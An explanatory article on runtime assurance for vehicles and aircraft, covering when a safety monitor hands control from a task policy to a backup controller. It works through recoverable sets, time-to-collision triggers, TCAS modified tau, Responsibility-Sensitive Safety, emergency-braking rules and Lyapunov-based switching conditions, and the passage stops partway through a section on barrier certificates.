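# When to hand control from a task policy to a backup controller

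## The task policy, the backup controller and what a switching condition must guarantee

Many moving machines have two controllers. The task policy carries out the machine's task, such as driving a route or flying a mission. It is often a neural network or another program too complicated to verify, and sometimes it is a person. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking to a stop, and is meant to keep the machine safe or return it to safety. A monitor uses a rule called the switching condition to select which controller's commands reach the brakes or motors. A takeover is a switch from the task policy to the backup controller, and a handback is a switch back to the task policy.

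Fighter aircraft already fly with such a monitor. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the task policy, and the roll and pull-up was the backup. Auto GCAS predicts the path of the recovery maneuver and starts the maneuver when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain. A steep dive at high altitude does not trigger it, because the recovery path would still clear the ground.

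Papers use different names for the parts. Hobbs and colleagues call them the primary controller and the backup controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), which builds the arrangement around neural networks, uses the terms high-performance controller, safe controller and safety monitor. Work on "safety filters", such as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), uses the terms fallback policy, monitor and intervention scheme, which is the rule for overriding the task policy's command. Some filters change that command only as much as safety requires, whereas a switching monitor replaces it entirely.

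### Simplex

The standard form of this arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) begins with the problem of factories that were afraid to change their software. In one anecdote, a research department improves a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refuses to install the improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code took the whole process down.

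The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and let them vote. But copies share their design errors, and voting leads to what the report calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings the system down. Sha and colleagues proposed redundancy between controllers that can compute different outputs, as long as both satisfy the same requirements. A new controller could then run on the real plant alongside a trusted one. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added bugs, and the report claims that performance could only improve. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives much the same reason for using the architecture around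 learned components, since plain replication remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults.

Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" put the idea in general terms. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarizes it as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem, and describes it as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show how the output can be correct whatever the unverified program does. Suppose a team has a fast sorting program that it cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that it can. The team lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, checks in one pass that the output is in order, and runs bubble sort if the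 check fails or a timer expires.

Control is harder because nobody can discard a bad command once the car has carried it out, and often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the state that the command leads to is within the region that the simple controller can handle. It rejects any command that might lead out of that region and gives the rest the "benefit of doubt". Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope.

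### Safe is not the same as recoverable

Suppose a car drives at speed v toward a stationary obstacle a distance d ahead. The obstacle fills the road, so the car cannot steer around it. Its backup controller applies full brakes, which always slow it at a = 8 m/s². Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a), so the backup succeeds only if d ≥ v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 400/16 = 25 m.

When the car is 24 m from the obstacle and still moving at 20 m/s, a collision is already certain, even though the car has not hit anything yet. Under full braking, v² − 2ad = 400 − 384 = 16, so the car reaches the obstacle two seconds later at 4 m/s.

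The safe set contains every state that violates no constraint at this moment, and for the car that means every state with d > 0. The recoverable set contains the safe states from which the backup controller, started now, never leaves the safe set. For the car these are the states with d ≥ v²/(2a). An invariant set is a set that the system never leaves under a given controller. (Usage differs here as well: Hobbs and colleagues call the first of these the constraint set and keep "safe set" for states that stay safe for all time.)

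The recoverable set is invariant under the backup controller. If the backup's whole path from some state is safe, then the rest of that path, from the next state onward, is safe too, so the next state is also recoverable. For the car, the margin is d − v²/(2a), the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) has a monitor built on the same quantity, "the room left if it started braking now". Under full braking, the distance left and the distance needed both shrink at the rate v, so the margin stays constant. At a steady 20 m/s, the margin shrinks by 20 m every second.

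Distance alone would be a poor guide to when to switch. The car cannot stop within 24 m at 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s it needs only 6.25 m.

Whether the car can recover depends on the backup as well as the car itself. If the backup braked at 4 m/s², the car would need 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the monitor would have to step in twice as far out. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that a filter with an ineffective fallback must intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. The largest set any backup can achieve is the viability kernel, the states from which some controller within the machine's physical limits could keep it safe for all time. Hobbs and colleagues compute it for a car and a wall with a maximum deceleration of 1, and its boundary is the braking formula with a = 1. Full braking keeps the car safe from every state in the kernel on its blocked road, but not on an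 open road, where a driver might still steer around the obstacle from 24 m.

A monitor that waits for a violation therefore always acts too late. Abate, Feron and Coogan explain in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that a monitor for a pure software system can report a fault when it detects one, but by the time a monitor recognizes that a physical system is about to break its specification, the system may have entered a region it cannot escape. A monitor that waits until the car has left the recoverable set also acts too late. At 24 m the braking rule correctly reports that the car is unrecoverable, but the backup controller can no longer prevent the violation. The monitor has to test the next state before the command that leads there takes effect.

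### The induction argument

Digital controllers act in steps, so the guarantee is proved by induction over steps. Hobbs and colleagues give the simplest version of the algorithm. Let R be the recoverable set and x the current state.

1. The system starts in R.
2. At each step the task policy proposes a command, and the monitor computes the state that this command would lead to.
3. If that next state is in R, the monitor lets the command through. The system is then in R at the next step, because the monitor has just checked it.
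4. If the next state is not in R, the monitor discards the command and the backup controller acts. The system was in R, and R is invariant under the backup, so it is in R at the next step too.
5. Either way the next state is in R, and the same reasoning applies again from there. Since R lies inside the safe set, the system never violates a constraint.

Suppose the car has a control step of 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, with 27 m left in which to stop, the task policy proposes holding speed. That would leave 25 m, exactly the braking distance, so the monitor allows it. With 26 m left, the same action would leave 24 m, so the monitor rejects it and the car brakes. One step later, the car has 24.04 m left and is moving at 19.2 m/s, at which its braking distance is 23.04 m. The margin between the distance left and the braking distance stays at 1 m.

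The decision to switch depends on the policy's command as well as the state. At 27 m, the switching condition must reject a command to accelerate at 3 m/s² but may accept a command to hold speed. Some designs avoid checking the command by assuming the worst one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) adapts Simplex to groups of robots. Its rule shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change possible in one control period and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller set. If the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², this rule switches at about 27.8 m even when the policy only proposes to hold speed. That is less than a meter earlier than necessary, but the difference grows with the length of the control period and with the gap between the policy's actual command and the worst possible one.

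The argument does not depend on how the task policy works. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* states that the system stays safe for all time under every task policy, from any certified starting state. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers can therefore replace the task policy without repeating the safety verification, and that the verification does not get harder as the policy grows more complex. They add that the arrangement raises confidence in safety but is not meant to replace having some confidence in the task policy.

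### What the argument rests on

The starting condition is the premise that fails most obviously. If an obstacle first comes into view when the car is 24 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, the car is outside R at step one and the proof does not apply. The other premises concern the backup controller, the model, the sensors and the clock.

The backup controller must behave as the proof assumes from every state in R, which depends on its isolation as well as its design. Sha lists as a separate property that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component. Nesti and colleagues achieve this by running the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated virtual machines on one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side leaves the monitor and the backup running. Hobbs and colleagues describe an approach that simulates the backup while the system runs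 instead of verifying it in advance, and keeps the latest path that passed the check so that it can be used if the next attempt fails.

The monitor also needs a correct model, because it uses the model to predict the next state and the braking distance. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². It then needs 40 m to stop, but the monitor still uses 8 m/s² and delays the takeover until the obstacle is 25 m away. The car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s, even though each step of the induction was correct, because the braking rate in the model was wrong. The usual remedy is to replace the single predicted state with a reachable set, meaning all the states the system could be in after a given time, allowing for unknown disturbances, and to require that every state in the set be recoverable.

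Sensing errors do similar damage. If the distance sensor reads 2 m too long, the monitor receives a reading of 27 m when the true distance is 25 m and allows one more step at full speed. Braking then starts from 23 m, and the car hits at nearly 6 m/s. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) argues that such failures are hard to detect when perception is learned, and that a robot often cannot act to restore confidence in its perception because it cannot control the cause, such as bad weather. It concludes that triggering the fallback is the only reasonable response. Auto GCAS has the opposite rule and must not start a recovery while a subsystem that supports it has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a broken navigation system, the aircraft might roll inverted and pull down into the ground. The two rules are compatible because the right response depends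 on whether the backup needs the sensor that failed.

Finally, the check must finish and the backup must act in time. At 20 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay uses up 2 m of margin, not counting delays in the sensors and brakes. According to Nesti and colleagues, neural networks make this worse because the hardware that speeds them up on average also makes their response times vary widely. They therefore run the monitor and the backup under a real-time operating system, and also switch to the backup when the network's output is late. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that existing methods for designing backups set no deadline for recovery, and so guarantee safety only eventually.

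### False and missed takeovers

When an assumption may not hold, designers add a safety margin, which can cause false takeovers. A false takeover is one the system did not need, while a missed takeover is one it needed that came too late or not at all. Suppose the monitor requires 10 m beyond the 25 m braking distance. This margin covers the 2 m sensor error but not the wet road. Now consider a task policy that drives at 20 m/s and would start braking at 6 m/s² when it is 35 m from the obstacle. It would stop after 33.3 m, short of the obstacle. The monitor unnecessarily takes over at 36 m, because one more step at 20 m/s would leave less than the required 35 m.

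The developers of Auto GCAS counted a recovery as unneeded, or a nuisance, if it came before an aware pilot would have acted. In a 1995 study to find that point, pilots flew toward the ground at various dive angles and speeds and started the recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The resulting criterion was that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins within 1.5 seconds of the moment when starting it would make the aircraft just scrape the ground.

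The balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms must be very rare, with elevator doors, where detecting a person in the way matters far more and a false alarm at worst makes someone take the stairs. Auto GCAS prevents fatal crashes, but one pilot said that a single unnecessary fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and it would then miss every takeover. The Auto GCAS requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions.

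### One question, four kinds of trigger

Every switching condition is meant to determine whether the backup controller will still succeed if the takeover waits one more step. For the car, this takes one line of arithmetic. It is much harder to determine for an aircraft near terrain or a robot among people, and the conditions in use differ in what they check instead.

Some monitors predict how long the system would take to break a constraint if it continued its current behavior. They compare this time to violation (time to collision, for a car) with a threshold used as a proxy for the time the backup needs.

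Some switching conditions test recoverability directly. Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance and have the monitor check whether the next state lies inside it, or the monitor can simulate the backup maneuver from that state while the system runs. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls these approaches value-based and rollout-based, respectively. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that all such switching logic is limited by how well it captures the backup's recoverable region. Checks prepared in advance need little computation at run time but are conservative when the certificate behind them is restrictive. Proofs made on demand shift that computation to run time and may not finish.

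When nobody can write down the system's equations, a safety critic can replace them. A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the risk of later failure from a state and a proposed action. Its estimates are only as good as its training data, and the induction argument does not carry over unless someone can bound its errors.

The fourth kind of trigger responds to uncertainty, such as signs that a neural network's input is unlike anything in its training data. It is the least direct of the four because uncertainty does not measure how much room the backup has left. The backup has plenty of room 200 m from the obstacle and almost none at 26 m, however uncertain the policy is. Uncertainty does matter when the monitor estimates distance with the same perception system the policy uses, because the computed margin is then as doubtful as the policy's command.

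## Triggers based on time to collision or time to violation

A car that is 60 m from a stationary obstacle and holds a speed of 20 m/s will reach it in 3 s. This time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks. The simplest trigger based on it hands control to the backup controller when the time to collision drops below a fixed threshold, such as 1.5 s. Radar measures the gap and the closing speed, so the monitor needs no model of the car or its brakes. Leaving out that model keeps the trigger simple but also causes most of its problems.

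Traffic engineers adopted time to collision to score near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring danger by the time left until two vehicles would collide. Later researchers often used 1.5 s as the cutoff for a serious conflict, based on human reaction time rather than the time a car needs to stop.

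People can judge time to collision by eye. An obstacle of width W at distance d fills a visual angle of about W/d, and at speed v that angle grows at Wv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the time to collision, so the driver doesn't need to know the obstacle's size or distance. Visual Expert's *Rear End Collisions* traces the observation to the astronomer Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel *The Black Cloud* and credits the psychologist David Lee with recognizing in 1976 what it meant for driving.

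Lee's theory also covers the braking itself. If a car brakes at a constant rate b, its time to collision changes at the rate db/v² − 1. The car stops short of the obstacle exactly when b ≥ v²/(2d), which makes this rate −0.5 or higher, so the time to collision falls by no more than half a second per second. With the running example's brakes (8 m/s²) and a speed of 20 m/s, the rate is −0.4 at 30 m, so the car stops. At 24 m it is −0.52, and the car hits. The rule helps a driver who is already braking, but it does not determine when a monitor should start braking, because that depends on how hard the car can brake.

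Time to violation extends time to collision to any safety constraint. The monitor assumes the system's present behavior will continue, predicts its path, and finds when that path first breaks the constraint. If a motor is at 80 °C, its limit is 100 °C and it warms by 0.5 °C per second, the time to violation is 40 s. Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, define time to collision as the longest time a vehicle can continue its current trajectory before it enters the set of colliding states. Replacing the colliding states with the states that break some other constraint gives a definition of time to violation. To be useful, the time to violation has to be compared with the time the backup needs. If the motor keeps warming for a minute after the backup cuts the load, a takeover 40 s before the predicted violation is too late.

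### Why one threshold cannot fit every speed

For the car, the backup succeeds if it starts at a distance of at least v²/(2a). Dividing that by v gives the time to collision at the last safe moment, v/(2a). It grows in proportion to speed, so a fixed threshold is right at one speed only. With full braking at 8 m/s² and a threshold of 1.5 s:

| Speed | Time to collision at the last safe moment | Gap when the 1.5 s trigger fires | Gap the brakes need | Result |
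|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.63 s | 15 m | 6.25 m | Stops 8.75 m short |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 s | 30 m | 25 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 30 m/s | 1.88 s | 45 m | 56.25 m | Hits at 13.4 m/s |

At 24 m/s (86 km/h), the 1.5 s threshold triggers the takeover at the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash. At lower speeds the takeover comes earlier than necessary, and at higher speeds it comes too late. At 10 m/s it comes almost 0.9 s early, which is enough time for an ordinary driver to brake late but safely. At 30 m/s the car crashes at 48 km/h.

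Raising the threshold to 1.88 s makes the backup brake early enough in the fast case, but at 10 m/s it then starts braking almost 19 m from the obstacle, three times the distance it needs. Cars also need to brake earlier on a wet road. With braking limited to 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s must start when the time to collision is 2 s, so the 1.5 s trigger is too late there too.

One fix is to let the threshold vary with speed as v/(2a). The condition d/v ≥ v/(2a) is then the braking rule d ≥ v²/(2a) with both sides divided by v, so the monitor tests whether the car is in the recoverable set and is no longer really a time-to-collision trigger.

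### Following closely at equal speed

Now suppose the car follows another at a distance of 5 m, both at 20 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite, its safest possible value, even though the car is dangerously close to the one ahead.

Then the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². After 0.37 s, the time to collision falls below 1.5 s, with a gap of about 4.5 m and a closing speed of about 3 m/s. Suppose the backup controller brakes at that instant, also at 8 m/s² and with no delay. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 3 m/s and the car hits the one ahead 1.5 s later. Any delay in the brakes makes the impact harder.

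Lee (1972), in *Theory of visual information available for vehicle control*, concluded that the danger of hitting a lead vehicle rises with how hard that vehicle is braking, as well as with the closing speed. The plain formula ignores braking, but some versions include it by assuming constant acceleration instead of constant speed. In the example, the time to collision then drops from infinity to 1.1 s the moment the lead car brakes, and if the backup acts at once, the cars stay 5 m apart. A 0.25 s delay in detecting the braking uses up all 5 m, and the time to collision is still infinite until the lead car brakes. The position is dangerous because the lead car might brake, and a forecast that assumes the car's present behavior will continue does not include that possibility.

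### Modified tau in aircraft collision avoidance

Designers of airborne collision avoidance faced the same problem. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) measures the distance r to another aircraft and the closing speed c, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its basic quantity, tau, is the time to collision, r/c.

Two aircraft on nearly parallel courses can drift together very slowly. At a closing speed of 36 knots, or 0.01 nautical miles per second, a 35-second threshold would allow them to come within 0.35 nautical miles of each other before any alert, and a slight turn by either could then bring them together within seconds. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau:

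τ_mod = (r² − D²) / (r c)

Here D is a fixed distance. The range test is met when τ_mod falls below the time threshold or when r is less than D. A separate test covers altitude. Above 20,000 feet, the current TCAS II uses a time threshold of 35 s and a D of 1.1 nautical miles for the advisories that tell pilots to maneuver.

With these values, the correction mainly matters when aircraft close slowly, which is where plain tau fails. The slow pair triggers the test at 1.29 nautical miles instead of 0.35, while for two aircraft meeting head-on at 900 knots, the distance changes only from 8.75 to 8.89 nautical miles.

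The fixed distance also causes some alerts for aircraft that would have passed each other without trouble, especially near airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. TCAS therefore reduces both the time and the distance at low altitude, to 15 s and 0.2 nautical miles in the lowest band in which it gives such advisories. Adding a fixed distance to the car's trigger would help with the car 5 m ahead, but a fixed distance has the same problem as a fixed time. Ten meters is too much in a traffic jam and too little at 30 m/s.

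### Time to brake, time to steer and time to react

Another repair replaces time to impact with time-to-brake, which is how long the car can carry on before full braking would no longer prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle it is d/v − v/(2a), so at 60 m and 20 m/s it is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 s. It also equals the car's margin in meters divided by its speed, so a threshold on time-to-brake means the same at every speed. A monitor that checks every 0.1 s and takes over when time-to-brake is under 0.1 s lets the car hold speed at 27 m and brakes at 26 m, as the recoverable-set test did.

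*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, uses a theorem prover to prove a condition of this kind. A vehicle starts at rest and may travel at most a distance L before it gets too close to a wall. The proof treats the task policy as a black box and assumes only that the vehicle's acceleration never exceeds A. The backup controller brakes at A, and the vehicle stops within L if braking begins when it has covered no more than L/2 and is moving at no more than √(AL). With A = 8 m/s² and L = 50 m, those limits are 25 m and 20 m/s, which match the last safe moment in the running example.

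The monitor checks only at intervals, so its threshold must be far enough before those limits that a vehicle crossing it just after one check is still within them at the next. Slagel and colleagues report that they found the longest permissible interval by attempting the proof. The condition is simple but crude, because the backup takes over even when a vehicle passes the halfway point at 5 m/s and could stop within 2 m.

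Time-to-steer is the corresponding time for swerving. The running example rules out swerving, so suppose instead that the obstacle is a stopped car and that moving 2 m sideways clears it. At a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², this takes √(2 × 2/8) = 0.71 s at any speed. A real car needs longer because its sideways acceleration takes time to build up. At 10 m/s, braking can wait slightly longer than steering. At 30 m/s, the driver has to brake 1.88 s before impact but can still swerve 0.71 s before it. Time-to-kickdown is the equivalent for accelerating, for instance to clear a junction before a crossing vehicle arrives. Söntges and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that takes the largest of the three times as the time-to-react, which is the time left until the last possible escape.

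A car can do more than these three maneuvers, though. It can brake and steer at once, or steer left and then right. A planner that tries many maneuvers may find an escape, but if it finds none, there may still be one it did not try. Söntges and Althoff note in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* that denser sampling makes search-based planners more likely to find a solution, but that these planners are still not suited to showing that none exists.

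Söntges and colleagues get around this with reachable sets. Their method works as follows.

1. A prediction tool computes every place that other road users could occupy over the next 3 s, assuming that they obey traffic rules and have limited speed and acceleration.
2. The algorithm picks a candidate moment on the car's intended path.
3. From there it computes a set containing every state the car could reach one time step later, removes the states that collide, and repeats the process until the 3 s are up.
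4. If no states remain, no escape exists from that moment on. If some remain, an escape may exist.
5. A binary search between now and the time to collision finds the earliest moment at which nothing remains. The search works because, once the last escape has gone, waiting cannot bring one back.

The car in the model is a point with limits on speed and acceleration. It is deliberately far more agile than a real car, so that the set of everything it can do includes everything a real car can do. If the modeled car is trapped, a real car in the same situation is too.

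In the simplest test, a car at 20 m/s approached a stationary obstacle in its lane on a rural road. With time steps of 0.01 s, the method showed that no escape existed after 0.79 s, and an optimizer found an evasive path that began at 0.72 s. The last moment at which the modelled car could still escape therefore lies between those times. At a T-intersection with three other road users and time steps of 0.1 s, the corresponding times were 0.5 s and 0.3 s. The optimizer's path from 0.4 s would have needed an acceleration of 10.9 m/s², just over the model's limit of 10 m/s².

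Checking one candidate moment took 0.2 to 86 ms, and took less time when the car had fewer options left, because there were fewer states to track. Predicting the motion of other road users added about 30 ms per road user. The guarantee covers only the 3 s horizon, so a path that is collision-free until then may still lead to a collision just afterward. Söntges and colleagues name safe end states as future work.

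The 0.79 s is an upper bound, which suits a system that acts only when a crash is certain and aims to soften it. Söntges and colleagues have such systems in mind and want them to leave the driver in control for as long as possible. A monitor that must prevent the crash needs a lower bound, such as the optimizer's 0.72 s, for which a maneuver that avoids the crash has been found. The backup must also be able to carry out that maneuver. If the backup can only brake, a car at 30 m/s that relies on time-to-react may keep going until 0.71 s before impact, more than a second after braking could last have prevented the crash. Time-to-brake is the right measure for a braking backup, even when a skilled driver could still avoid the crash.

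### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Time-to-brake still depends on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye dropped that prediction in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gives a minimum distance to the car ahead, on the assumption that it may brake as hard as it can at any moment:

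d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

The rear car moves at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a response time ρ before it brakes, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops. Subtracting the last term, the distance the front car covers, gives the gap that the maneuver could use up.

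For the two cars following each other at 20 m/s, with a = 3 m/s², both braking rates at 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s, the minimum distance is 14.3 m. By the formula, the 5 m gap is far too short even before either car brakes, when the time to collision is infinite. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero, and with a response time of 0.1 s the minimum distance is 27.8 m, the same figure that the worst-case rule of Mehmood and colleagues gave for a car checked every 0.1 s.

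The rule's weakness is its constants. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 6 m/s² while the front car might brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance at 20 m/s rises from 14.3 m to 23.9 m. Bounds that cover every car on every road surface would require gaps so long that other drivers would keep cutting in, and each cut-in creates a new violation. Narrower bounds exclude some events that do happen. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety handles those events by assigning blame, so a rear car that kept its distance is not at fault if the front car behaves outside the agreed bounds. That may settle a liability dispute, but the occupants can still be hurt.

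### What each measure assumes about the future

| Measure | Assumed future | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Both vehicles keep their present speeds | Infinite when following at equal speed; a fixed threshold fits one speed only |
| Modified tau | Closing speed stays constant, except that anything may happen within a fixed distance | Alerts for aircraft that would have passed safely |
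| Time-to-brake | The car carries on, then brakes at a known rate; others move as predicted | Takeovers while a driver could still steer clear |
| Time-to-react | The car carries on, then makes the best maneuver physically possible | Too late for a backup that only brakes; more computation |
| RSS distance | The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as its bound allows, and the car responds late | Long gaps, and dependence on the chosen bounds |
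| Time to violation along the policy's plan | The task policy does what it currently plans | Relies on the component that nobody has verified |

Using the policy's own plan to predict collisions removes many false takeovers. In the earlier example, the policy drives at 20 m/s and starts braking at 6 m/s² when it is 35 m from the obstacle. A constant-speed trigger set at 1.88 s, the threshold needed for cars at 30 m/s, takes control at 37.5 m, before the policy starts braking. A monitor that follows the plan predicts that the car will stop 1.7 m short of the obstacle, so it does not intervene.

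But the plan may change, or the policy may not carry it out. If the policy does not brake at 35 m, the monitor has 10 m to detect this before the vehicle reaches the 25 m braking distance. The plan is therefore a reasonable basis for delaying a takeover until 25 m, but not for continuing past that point. A monitor that assumes the worst case does not rely on any plan, but it requires more road space.

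### Automatic emergency braking: rules and results

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars uses these triggers, with the human driver as the task policy. UN Regulation No. 152, in force since 2020, sets the requirements for cars and vans in the European Union and other countries that apply it. EU law has required such braking on every new car since July 2024. The system must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². In tests against a stationary car, a passenger car must avoid contact from speeds up to 40 km/h, and from 60 km/h it may still hit the stationary car at up to 35 km/h.

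A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 12.3 m to stop from 40 km/h, which is a time to collision of 1.11 s. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h at the same rate takes 18.3 m, or 1.10 s. If we ignore the time the brakes need to build up force, a car with a fixed threshold of about 1.1 s would pass both tests. The regulation therefore allows a fixed threshold even though it triggers too late to prevent a collision at higher speeds.

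The US standard, FMVSS 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024, is much more demanding. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), brake automatically for imminent collisions with vehicles at up to 90 mph and with pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The standard also tests for false activation by having a car drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. To stop for a stationary car from 62 mph with full braking at 8 m/s², the system has to start braking 48 m away, at a time to collision of 1.73 s, so a threshold of 1.1 s would be much too late.

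Most carmakers have until September 1, 2029 to comply, and small ones have a year longer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, sued in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues report that the court has had the case on hold since that February. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both deadlines back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The existing dates stand unless NHTSA completes the rulemaking, as Jacob (2026) points out in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*, though some trade outlets reported the extension as settled.

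NHTSA supported its proposal with preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, whose systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to Jacob and to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The high-speed failures could come from a late or fixed threshold or from a sensor that detects the obstacle too late, and the reports do not separate the two. The low-light failures suggest a problem with the sensors. Lack of equipment is no longer the issue, since IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary program have now fitted it to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

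Carmakers worry about the opposite error. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, gives the Alliance's view that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and that the standard as written would make cars drive erratically and confuse their drivers. The timings partly support this complaint. At 62 mph, the system must brake 1.73 s before impact, while a driver who means to change lanes can wait until about 0.7 s. During the second in between, a monitor that measures only distance and speed can't distinguish an inattentive driver who needs the takeover from an attentive one who is about to change lanes. Waiting for the driver's last chance to steer would avoid false takeovers, but the system would then fail the no-contact test.

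Recent evidence on false interventions comes mostly from complaints about trucks rather than from controlled tests. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* describes an investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle in the road. Other truckers blamed false braking on overpass shadows and guardrails on curves. The complaints can't be turned into a rate without a count of trucks or miles, but some of them show how dangerous a false takeover can be. In those cases the truck came to a complete stop in its lane, and any driver following closely at the same speed had an infinite time to collision just before the truck braked.

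## Triggers based on a recoverable set computed in advance

A fixed time threshold is inaccurate for the car because it doesn't account for braking. The braking rule does, by requiring that the margin h = d − v²/(2a) not be negative when the road is blocked. Engineers can't derive such a formula by hand for an aircraft or a power network, but they can compute a function of the state before deployment. The monitor then only has to evaluate that function once per step and check its sign.

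The function can be positive on only part of the recoverable set. The backup still succeeds from every state in that part, but the monitor switches to it earlier than necessary.

### Ellipsoids from a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function of the state whose steady decrease proves that a system settles. If such a function V never increases while the backup controller acts, any path that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c, so the states with V ≤ c form an invariant set. If none of these states violates a safety constraint, they are all recoverable.

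The earliest method for computing Simplex switching conditions used this idea, according to Yang, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. It applies to linear systems, ẋ = Ax + Bu, with a linear backup u = Kx. The Lyapunov function is quadratic, V = xᵀPx with P a positive definite matrix, so the states with V ≤ 1 fill an ellipsoid. V falls everywhere except at the resting point if the matrix

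(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)

is negative definite. A solver looks for the largest ellipsoid that meets this condition and stays within the safety constraints and the limits of the actuators. All of these conditions are linear in the inverse of P, and the volume grows with the square root of that inverse's determinant. This makes the search a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

Braking at a constant rate is not linear feedback, so the car needs a different backup for this example. Let x be the car's position relative to a target point 100 m short of the obstacle, positive beyond the target. The backup commands an acceleration of −0.05x − 0.25v, which brings the car to rest at the target and reverses it if it overshoots. The function V = 0.05x² + v² then changes at the rate −0.5v², so it never rises. The largest ellipse that does not extend past the obstacle is V ≤ 500. Inside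 it, the backup commands at most 7.5 m/s², which the brakes can deliver.

At 20 m/s, this ellipse covers distances from 55 m to 145 m. The monitor therefore takes over at 55 m, although full braking would work from 25 m. Because an ellipse is bounded in every direction, it also leaves out a car 200 m away, which has plenty of room. A solver would find better values than these hand-picked ones, but the set would still be an ellipse.

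### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can take other shapes. It is a function h of the state with three properties:

1. h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
2. h(x) ≥ 0 in every state from which the system may start.
3. ∇h(x) · f(x, u_b(x)) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

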